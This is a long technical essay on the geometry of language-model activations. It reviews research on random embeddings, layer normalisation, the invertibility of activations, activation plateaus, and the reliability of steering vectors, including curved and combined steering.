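Another commenter blamed always taking the most probable next word for a default guess as specific as the Mormon church. A phrase chosen this way can be unlikely even if each word is probable. If ten words in a row each have a probability of 60%, the probability of the whole phrase is only 0.6%. After "a person who is not a member of the", *Church* is an obvious continuation, and few churches have names that often follow "member of the Church of". When Watkins gave GPT-4 a definition that broke off after *Church*, over 30% of its continuations completed the Mormon church's name and almost all the others added "of England".

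The commenter predicted that drawing words at random by their probabilities would give a more representative range of definitions. With moderate randomness, GPT-4 still produced definitions about holes, small round objects and non-Christians, so the method of choosing words is probably only part of the explanation.

A third commenter suggested an explanation for contradictions such as "a thing that is not a thing", which appeared in several models. After "a thing that is not a", the commenter suggested, the model attends to the defined word to find a suitable ending, but gets no useful information from it and defaults to repeating an earlier word. If so, blocking attention to the first *thing* should make the model produce a sensible ending. This test would help distinguish a default guess from a meaning that the model assigns to the vector, but Watkins did not report trying it.

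### Why distance matters

A default guess explains what many of the definitions are about, but not why they depend on the distance from the centroid. Commenters on the original experiment suspected layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it. GPT-J's centroid is 1.718 from the origin. A random displacement is nearly perpendicular to it, so a point at distance r from the centroid has

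cosine with the centroid = 1.718 / √(1.718² + r²)

| Distance from centroid | Cosine with the centroid | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 10.1 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 500 |

After layer normalisation, the first layer receives little more than a vector's direction. At small distances, every random point has almost the same direction as the centroid. All tokens share this direction, so it carries no information about any particular word, and a default guess would be unsurprising. At distances between about 2 and 10, the random part mostly determines the direction. The first layer therefore receives a very different input for each point, which could produce the varied definitions.

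The change in direction can't explain why group membership returns at large distances. Between distance 10 and distance 10,000, a point moving straight out from the centroid turns by only about 10 degrees, but its length grows a thousandfold. If the vector is 10,000 long instead of the usual 2, each layer's addition hardly changes its direction. Every later layer would then receive nearly the same raw input, with almost none of the processing earlier layers normally contribute, and the model might again have too little information to do more than guess.

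This account is inferred from the architecture and has not been tested. One could test it by shrinking vectors from distance 10,000 to a length of 2 and asking the model to define them again. If their length was the problem, the definitions should become varied again. A very long vector also does not always lead to the default guess, since some models produced nonsense at large distances.

One of Watkins's observations supports the role of direction. GPT-J gave the usual definition about group membership at the origin, but varied definitions at random points only 0.05 away. The origin and these points are all about 1.72 from the centroid, so distance from the centroid can't explain the difference. Layer normalisation can explain it, because it greatly enlarges these short vectors, whose directions are random. Near the centroid, by contrast, a step of 0.05 turns the vector by less than 2 degrees.

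Watkins at first found the layer-normalisation explanation plausible, but later argued that the empty-string results rule out a central role for it, since those prompts contain only ordinary tokens. This is a good argument against layer normalisation as the source of the themes, but it doesn't explain why random vectors produce them more at some distances than at others, because an empty string has no distance to vary. Both explanations can therefore be right. The model may have a default guess for missing information, while a vector's direction and length determine how much usable information it provides.

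At middle distances, GPT-J's definitions probably carry some information. When Watkins moved a random point by 0.1, GPT-J usually gave exactly the same definition, so the definition depends on where the vector lies. One commenter speculated that vectors at distances of 5 to 10 resemble concepts that normally take several tokens, such as *spotted salamander*. That could explain the variety of definitions, but it remains a guess. A random point has no correct definition to compare with GPT-J's.

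### How far a word's definition reaches

Watkins also started from real words and moved away from them. In the first experiment, the direction was related to a word's first letter. GPT-J defined *hatred* as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". As the distance grew, the definition became "a feeling of hatred", then "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving in random directions had the same effect.

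Watkins later measured how quickly this happens by adding random vectors to ten words, including *trumpet*, *thief* and *DNA*, using 100 vectors at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. As the added vector grew longer, fewer of the definitions matched the original word. Circular definitions, which used the word to define itself, became more common at first and then disappeared. Traces of the original definitions remained even at 4.6, more than four times the usual distance between a token and the centroid.

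In a second version, Watkins rescaled each displaced vector to match the original word's distance from the centroid. The definitions then disappeared much closer to the word, and almost no trace of them remained beyond a distance of 1.

Layer normalisation may explain most of this difference. A token's embedding is the centroid plus the word's own part, which is about 1 long. The table compares the length of the word's own part with the length of the whole vector, assuming that the centroid, the word's part and the random vector are perpendicular to each other:

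| Length of the random vector | Word's share without rescaling | Word's share with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Rescaling shrinks the word's part of the vector but leaves the centroid unchanged, so the word's share falls faster. The share reaches 0.20 at a random length of 2.35 with rescaling, where the definitions had almost vanished, and at 4.6 without it, where the last traces of them remained. This approximate calculation suggests that GPT-J can recognise a word until its share of the vector falls to about a fifth.

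The random points also provide a baseline for the strange definitions of mixtures. GPT-J defined the point halfway between *London* and *radio* as "a place where people gather to drink alcohol and socialize", and one random point, at distance 2 from the centroid, as "a place where people gather to eat, drink, and be merry". A definition like this can therefore appear without any contribution from *London* or *radio*.

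## What happens when activations move to places that no text produces?

Text can supply only token embeddings at a model's input, but an activation in a later layer depends on all the text up to its position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token texts, so it is harder to tell whether text could have produced a given point in activation space than it is at the input.

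### Different texts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that any two different texts have zero probability of producing the same activation in a standard language model, even though layer normalisation removes differences in vector length.

The proof uses the squared distance between the two texts' last activations, which is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. The distance can't be zero everywhere, because one can always construct parameters that give the two texts different last activations. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of landing on a set with no volume, and gradient descent does not move them onto one.

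The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. If Llama 3.1 8B stores each of an activation's 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, there are at most about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible activations. There are more texts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation.

In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared activations among 100,000 texts, or about five billion pairs. But some pairs were very close. The table gives the smallest distance between any two texts:

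| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found a similar increase with depth in Llama 3 and Qwen models. It largely disappeared after a correction for the greater length of later activations, so the increase doesn't mean that later layers separate texts better. Rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, and rounding to 4 bits produced a few.

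Since different texts produce different activations, one can recover a text from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SIPIT, tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 small. It needs the activations at every position, not only the last.

### Adding a vector misses all of them

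In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the same activation as steering, which adds a vector to a model's activation. A model can read only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite and their activations are isolated points. Even with no limit on length, the prompts would be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a countable set of points has no volume.

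Adding a random vector to an activation moves it, with probability 1, to a point that no prompt produces. The vectors used in practice are usually the average activation for one set of prompts minus the average for another. They need a separate proof because they depend on the same parameters as the activations. Under mild conditions, such as prompts of varying length, they also move activations to points that no prompt produces, with probability 1.

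Adding the right vector can still move one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. But Mishra and colleagues proved that if one keeps adding this vector, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

### Missing every point does not mean being far away

The theorems don't show how far steered activations are from natural ones. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Likewise, the theorems apply even to a steering vector a billionth of a unit long, which would hardly affect the model. To show that steering takes a model somewhere unusual, one has to measure the distance between the new activations and natural ones.

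Mishra and colleagues steered the activations of small chat versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 with two vectors, one for refusing requests and one for a persona, using ten prompts for each. They then ran SIPIT on the activations, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position.

The method recovered the prompts from natural activations, where the correct token gave a distance of about zero. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. The model behaved normally when given this prompt.

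At the first position, the distance between a steered activation and the original equals the length of the added vector, so it largely depends on the steering strength the experimenter chose. The distance is therefore less informative than the finding that no other token was closer to the steered activation than the original was. Similarly, *king* remains the nearest word to *king* − *man* + *woman*.

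At the first position, the search covers every possible token. But it is limited to prompts of the same length, and a longer prompt might produce activations closer to the steered ones. The researchers therefore put up to 64 example exchanges before the prompt. In Llama, this moved the natural activations farther from the steered ones, and in the other models it did not bring them close. Llama could also copy a steered answer word for word when told to, but its activations were different, so the same text can come from different internal states.

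Without knowing how far apart the activations of similar prompts typically are, it is hard to say whether the steered activations are unusually far from those that text produces. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work. Another approach is to test whether the model responds differently to the steered activations.

### Plateaus and borders

In Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024), rotating an activation in an early layer of GPT-2 small towards a random direction hardly changed the model's predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. At that angle, the part of the vector in the new direction is already 0.64 times as long as the original activation, and the part in the original direction is 0.77 times as long. The region around an activation where predictions stay stable is called an activation plateau. Random points with the same average and spread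 as real activations had no such plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the space between two real activations, A and B. They replaced the activation after the first layer with

A + α × (B − A)

and measured how far the last layer's activation moved as α went from 0 to 1. For a sentence about a house at the end of the street that "was very" or "was in", the output of Qwen2 0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers conclude that prompts with different meanings lie in different stable regions with sharp borders, while similar prompts share a region.

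The jump is surprising, though the change alone is not, as with the mixtures of *apples* and *bananas*. Untrained OLMo models showed no such jump, and their output changed almost evenly along the path on 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

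The stable regions are also much larger than the regions within which no individual unit switches on or off. On a path that crossed one border between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2 0.5B typically switched.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and their borders sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement. To find out which part of a layer was responsible, they replaced each part's output with its average over the whole path. Doing this to the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus, but doing it to the attention parts hardly changed them. The plateaus don't require layer normalisation, since they were almost the same in a version of the model retrained to work without it.

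### Are single concepts special?

On a plateau, small changes to an activation have little effect on the model's output. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether this is equally true in all directions, or whether a change along a single concept has more effect than a change of the same size spread over two.

Their main model was Gemma 2 9B. They took activations from layer 2 for 30 short pieces of web text and rotated each one by an angle θ:

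new activation = cos θ × a + sin θ × (length of a) × d

Here a is the original activation and d is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, so the length stays the same. They measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved and took the median over the 30 texts. The plateau "breaks" at the angle where this median passes a threshold, which they set for each pair of directions at half the largest distance that both could reach on their own.

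To get a direction for a concept, they took the difference between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. They made 33 directions, covering ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and concepts such as wealth and tense. From these they formed 318 pairs with little overlap.

For each pair, they rotated activations towards many different mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of change along each direction, measured so that 1 is enough to break the plateau on its own. They then looked for the exponent p that best fits the points where mixtures break it:

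xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, only the total size of the change then matters, once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. If p is above 2, the circle bulges towards a square, and a mixture has to be larger than a change along either concept alone. For an even mixture, the required size is 2^(1/2 − 1/p):

| Exponent p | Size of an even mixture that breaks the plateau |
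|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 2.4 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| infinite | 1.41 |

For wealth and gender, p was 2.40. If each of two such directions broke the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture would break it at about 32 degrees. This is a small difference, but it was consistent across many pairs:

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
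| Concepts | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions with the largest effect | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Averaged differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions in the third row come from a search, without labelled examples, for the changes that most affect later layers.

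The differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control, because they are made the same way as the concept directions except that the paired texts share no concept. Their exponent was close to 2, so subtracting real activations does not by itself explain the result for concepts. As the researchers rotated concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

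The result for concepts also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. The average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, thresholds and source texts. The method also worked in Gemma, where Janiak and colleagues had not found the usual jump, but the two studies changed the activations differently.

### Correcting interference between concepts

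Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's explanation starts from interference between concepts in superposition. By the earlier estimate for random directions, when 100 concepts are summed in 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an absent concept is typically about 0.16 in size instead of 0. If every layer calculated with such errors, they could build up.

A model could prevent this by suppressing small readings and keeping large ones. Cubing, for example, turns 0.16 into 0.004 but leaves 1 unchanged. A change in a random direction adds a little to the readings for many concepts, so the model would suppress most of it, producing a plateau. The model is less likely to suppress a change of the same size along one concept's direction.

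If the exponent were 2, single concepts could not all have more effect than mixtures. If all directions were equally sensitive, mixtures would have as much effect as single concepts. If some were more sensitive than others, a mixture of two sensitive concepts would have more effect than a less sensitive concept on its own.

The researchers tested their method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many concepts as neurons. The exponents were between 3 and 3.4 for the network's true concept directions, which are known. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. If the directions measured in language models are similarly inaccurate, the true exponents there could be higher than the measured ones. But the small network applies a cubed function to its neurons, so it may favour single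 concepts more strongly than a language model does.

In preliminary work, the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts. This is the most important evidence against treating the exponent as a sign of concepts. An exponent above 2 is not sufficient for a direction to be a concept, though it may be necessary.

Plateaus also have other possible explanations. A commenter on the 2024 report argued that they should appear even without superposition, because a model that works well has to treat similar inputs similarly. Alternatively, activations may lie near a curved surface, the activation manifold, and the model may move nearby points back towards it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept both possibilities, but point out that the difference between concepts and controls would remain.

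The error-correction explanation predicts that more accurate concept directions have higher exponents. Lower exponents for these directions would count against it, as would exponents well above 2 in untrained models. Better controls have already weakened an earlier finding. In the 2024 report, moving towards another real activation had more effect than moving in a random direction, but Heimersheim later added that the choice of random directions might explain much of this difference.

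### Synthetic activations in GPT-2

If an activation is just a sum of concepts, it should be possible to build a realistic one from parts. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder to split a real activation into directions and strengths, replaced the directions but kept the strengths, and added the results.

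They chose the new directions in three ways: at random; by matching how often each direction is active in ordinary text; or by also matching the angles between the strongest direction and the others. They then moved real activations towards these sums and recorded where the output changed fastest. The table gives the average position in steps of 0.5 units, and as a percentage of the way to the target:

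| Target | Steps | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 52% |
| Sum with matched frequencies and angles | 43.5 | 56% |
| Sum with matched frequencies | 49.6 | 57% |
| Sum of directions picked at random | 51.3 | 55% |
| Random point | 52.5 | 65% |

When distance was measured in steps, the sum with matched angles was almost as effective as a real activation, and the researchers conclude that activations are more than a "bag" of directions. But much of that sum's advantage came from being closer to the starting point. When distance was measured as a share of the way to each target, all three sums gave similar results, which fell between those for real activations and those for random points.

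The researchers then moved from the synthetic activations towards random points, to see whether the synthetic activations also had plateaus around them. Real activations had the widest plateaus. The plateaus around sums with matched angles were no wider than those around random points, and the plateaus around sums with only matched frequencies were even narrower. Errors in the sparse autoencoder explained little of the difference.

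In this model, adding directions that each occur in real activations does not produce a vector that the model processes like a real activation. The test covered only one layer of a small model, and the match between the angles was imperfect. The test also did not control for which directions tend to occur together, so some sums may have combined concepts that rarely appear in the same text, like *cat* and *integral*.

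## Can concepts be added and subtracted inside a language model?

GPT-2 small did not process a sum of many concept directions the way it processes a real activation. Steering is a less demanding use of addition, because it adds a single direction to a real activation. Researchers have used it to change the language, style and truthfulness of a model's answers.

### Concepts as directions

In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the linear representation hypothesis an exact form. In their definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates, a direction v represents a yes-or-no attribute if moving along it makes the attribute more probable:

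P(attribute | h + αv) > P(attribute | h)

Here h is an activation and α is a positive number.

At the model's last step, this follows from simple arithmetic. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the probability of each token y is proportional to e^(h · u(y)), where u(y) is the token's output vector. Adding αv to h therefore multiplies the odds of *queen* against *king* by

e^(α × v · [u(queen) − u(king)])

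If the dot product is 0.5 and α is 2, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 for any text. A change in an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this increase, because every later layer processes the changed activation.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". Steering depends on two of the stronger versions: that a concept has the same direction for every input, and that moving farther in that direction gives more of the concept.

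### How to make a steering vector

Steering vectors usually come from contrasting texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun filled in the short-sighted answer in one copy and the patient answer in another, then recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat at the answer letter in layer 13. The steering vector s is the average difference over 250 questions:

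s = average of [a(short-sighted) − a(patient)]

new activation = a + λs

where a is an activation and λ is the steering strength. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one question. The program then adds λs at every step while the model writes.

A vector for German works the same way. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, averaged activations over 260 German texts, subtracted the average over 260 English ones, and scaled the result to length 1. They added this vector to Llama 3.1 8B while the model answered the English question "How can I improve my time management skills?" The answer stayed on topic but was in German, beginning "Hier sind einige Tipps, um deine Zeitmanagement Fähigkeiten zu verbessern" ("Here are some tips to improve your time management skills").

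The layer and the strength both matter. Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and hardly worked at any strength in the latest layer tested. A vector for short answers worked best in the middle layers.

### From Poland to Warsaw

Researchers can add concepts to a model's activations by steering. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether models also do such arithmetic on their own.

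In one experiment, GPT-2 Medium was given a prompt that named the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed that the most probable token was *Poland* after layer 18 and *Warsaw* after layer 19. The feed-forward part of layer 19 had added a vector that acted as the offset *Warsaw* − *Poland*.

To test whether this vector works for other countries, they inserted it while the model processed the nonsense text "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The text doesn't mention capitals, and the unmodified model would continue with *China*. When the vector replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23, the most probable next token became *Beijing*.

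This example worked better than most. Across all countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, but came first only 21.3% of the time. A vector for capital letters put the right answer first 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. The most common failure for capital cities was that the vector had no real effect, which happened in about 37% of cases. Occasionally the model gave the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

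The mechanism appeared only in relations where each word has one counterpart. It also played little part when the prompt already contained the answer, since the model could use attention to copy the answer. In the larger GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capital letters but less well for capital cities and the past tense.

Later work used better vectors. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), a country-to-capital vector worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J continued "A couple years ago I visited Italy, and I was in" with *Rome*, and a similar sentence about Mongolia with *Ulaanbaatar*. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama 2, arithmetic on plural nouns such as *cows* worked with either their meaning filter or their spelling filter. Arithmetic on verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the spelling filter, possibly because verb agreement has little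 to do with meaning.

Models therefore use something like word-vector arithmetic for some facts. The low success rates in GPT-2 show that a single fixed vector accounts for only part of how it recalls those facts.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering vectors often work on average but fail on individual inputs. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that many inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector made the intended answer less likely.

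Braun looked for the cause in 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and opinions of AI assistants. For each question, Braun measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Steering was more reliable when the 250 differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If all n differences have length 1 and a cosine of c with each other, then

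cosine(one difference, steering vector) = √(c + (1 − c)/n)

With 250 differences and c = 0.5, this is 0.71. With c = 0.05 it is 0.23, so the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to every difference it came from. It is a poor description of each difference, even though it is still the best single summary of them all.

Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed distinct groups along the steering direction instead of overlapping. Seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar performance, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others.

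Two papers from 2026 support the link with geometry. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found that simple measures of separation strongly predict steering success across several model families. In artificial data with known concept directions, these measures also tracked how close the calculated vector was to the true direction. *Look Before You Steer* studied directions from sparse autoencoders and found that the best predictor was how densely other directions surround a given direction. How often the directions were active together added little to the prediction.

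These results are correlations, and *Signatures of Steerability* points out that something else could cause both the separation and the success of steering. Measuring the separation is still useful in practice, because a researcher can do it before trying to steer.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by their geometry. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model does not represent the concept for such prompts. But an activation without the concept might well point away before steering, so some of these cases may only have needed stronger steering. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the model was very sensitive to small changes. Steering had almost no effect there, probably because its results were unpredictable.

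### Too much of a vector

Applying a steering vector too strongly can damage the text. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the intended concept appeared most often at about 40% of the maximum strength tested. Fluency collapsed only above that strength.

Layer normalisation may explain this, because it rescales the activation after the steering vector is added. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the new activation has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one. If it is three times as long, the cosine is 0.32, and the next layer receives mostly the steering vector and little information about the text.

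*Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that text consistently became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. The text broke down sooner when the vector pushed towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one. Standard measures of knowledge and fluency did not predict the breakdown.

The loss of fluency can be small at moderate steering strengths. When *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steered the values that answers emphasise, average fluency fell only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale.

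### Straight and curved paths

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If natural activations lie near a curve, the line may leave it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used four tasks, with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, such as *Friday*, they averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages, using the 64 main dimensions of the activations, and used this curve as the activation manifold. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months, which repeat, and open for letters and ages.

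They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each point on it is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, as

√(½ × Σ(√p − √q)²)

and added up small steps to get distances along the curve. The table shows how closely two ways of measuring distance between activations matched these output distances:

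| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are less striking than they look. If the 91 ages are roughly evenly spaced along both curves, both distances are roughly proportional to the difference in age, so the correlation between them is close to 1 whatever shape the curves have. The researchers also supplied the order of the letters and ages when they fitted the curves.

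Changing the activations is a stronger test. Wurgaft and colleagues moved from one average activation to another, such as from *Tuesday* to *Friday*, in 50 steps along either the curve or the straight line. At each step they inserted the new activation into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-consecutive days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

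To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they compared each one with the nearest point q on the output curve using

−log Σ√(p × q)

which is zero if the two are identical. They added this up over the path:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path scored 2.8 times as high.

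The geometry of a circle explains why the length of the path matters. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two neighbouring days would be 0.90 from the centre, almost on the circle. For days three apart, the midpoint would be 0.22 from the centre, where all seven days are about equally close. A straight line is therefore a good approximation only for short moves.

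The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and moved towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

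A further test used the prompt to teach the model a new structure, listing 25 arbitrary words in the order of a random walk between neighbours on a five-by-five grid. Moving along a surface fitted to the activations changed either the vertical or the horizontal position in the grid with little effect on the other. Moving along a straight path again produced jumps.

### Was the comparison fair?

The two paths differed both in shape and in how much of the activation Wurgaft and colleagues replaced. On the straight path, they replaced all of it with a point between two averages, while on the curved path they replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. Keeping the rest could make the outputs more natural regardless of the path's shape.

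Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran the same four tasks on the chat version of the model and limited both paths to 64 dimensions. The advantage of the curve almost disappeared:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path | Target is the most probable token at the end of either path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.1014 | 29% |
| Months | 0.115 | 0.112 | 100% |
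| Letters | 0.023 | 0.026 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.208 | 0.188 | 100% |

The first two columns again show how unnatural the outputs were, but on a different scale from the earlier table. This suggests that much of the original difference came from how much of the activation the researchers replaced.

The result for weekdays is inconclusive, because neither path affected the model much. A weekday was the most probable token at only about one point in twenty. For ages, the curved path still passed through 95% of the ages in between, so it did produce the ordered changes that Wurgaft and colleagues described. Their backward search supports the curve independently, because it compares the shapes of paths and does not depend on the unequal replacement.

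A practical drawback of curved paths is that fitting one requires a label for each activation, the order of the labels, and a decision about whether the curve closes. Weekdays provide all of this, but refusal and flattery have no obvious order of points, a problem Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

Oozeer and colleagues avoid labels for individual prompts by training a small network on the distances between the model's outputs. For weekdays, the method's paths were about 12 times as natural as the straight and curved ones, and the target was the most probable token at the end of the path 76% of the time. But for letters and ages, its paths were less natural than both alternatives. The method also replaces the whole activation, so this comparison is unequal too.

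Like ordinary steering, the method Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Curveball Steering* needs only two contrasting groups of activations. They estimated curvature by dividing the distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance, and found it varied between concepts such as power-seeking and self-awareness. In two small models, curved steering worked better than straight steering, and the advantage was largest where the curvature was high. However, their method lengthens distances in regions where the networks that learned the surface give different results, so some of the measured curvature may reflect a lack of data.

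The straight line is a sensible first choice for most purposes. It takes one subtraction to make and one addition to apply, and it is accurate enough for short moves. The curve is worth fitting when the concept has a known order and the values in between matter. Even then, almost no point on a fitted curve is an activation that text can produce exactly, so the curve's advantage can only be that it stays closer to such activations than the line does.

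### Adding two concepts at once

If two concepts have directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, adding both changes the reading for the first concept by

α₁ + α₂ × cosine(v₁, v₂)

If two concept directions are perpendicular, adding a vector along the second doesn't change the reading along the first. If their cosine is 0.3 and both vectors are added at strength 4, the second adds an unintended 1.2 to the first reading. This covers only the first effect of the addition, since later layers may still mix the two concepts.

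Kang and colleagues found, as expected, that adding two vectors worked when they were nearly perpendicular and each was added at its own best layer. It became less reliable as the cosine between the vectors rose, which happened in later layers with the vectors for language and short answers.

One of their successful examples combines German with short answers. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is, it replied "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" ("Vaccine protects against infections: no infection: no illness, no pain"). The reply is short and in German, but it has grammatical mistakes and leaves out herd immunity.

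A larger test gave less encouraging results. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal or humorous writing, and tried all 126 pairs on nine models. Their score combines success at each goal with the relevance of the answer, using an average that stays low if any part is low. For example, 90 and 30 give 45 instead of the ordinary average of 60.

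| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adding both vectors at fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Strengths that adapt to the activation, trained separately | 64.8 |
| Asking for both in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Strengths that adapt to the activation, trained together | 82.5 |

All three steering methods in the table add the same two directions, so the large differences between them come from how much of each direction the program adds at each point. Training the strengths together helps because adding each direction changes the activations that determine the strength of the other.

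Steering with fixed strengths also damaged other abilities. In two Llama models, average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 70.7% without steering to 62.3% with one vector and 41.6% with two. When the strengths were trained together, accuracy was 63.9%.

The two studies are compatible. Gurgurov and colleagues added each vector at every layer, while Kang and colleagues chose one layer for each. Plain addition can work, but its success depends heavily on which layers the vectors are added to.

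### Have researchers tried unrelated concepts?

German and brevity are unrelated, but one answer can easily have both because they concern different aspects of a text, language and length. *Cat* and *integral* would conflict because both would be the answer's topic.

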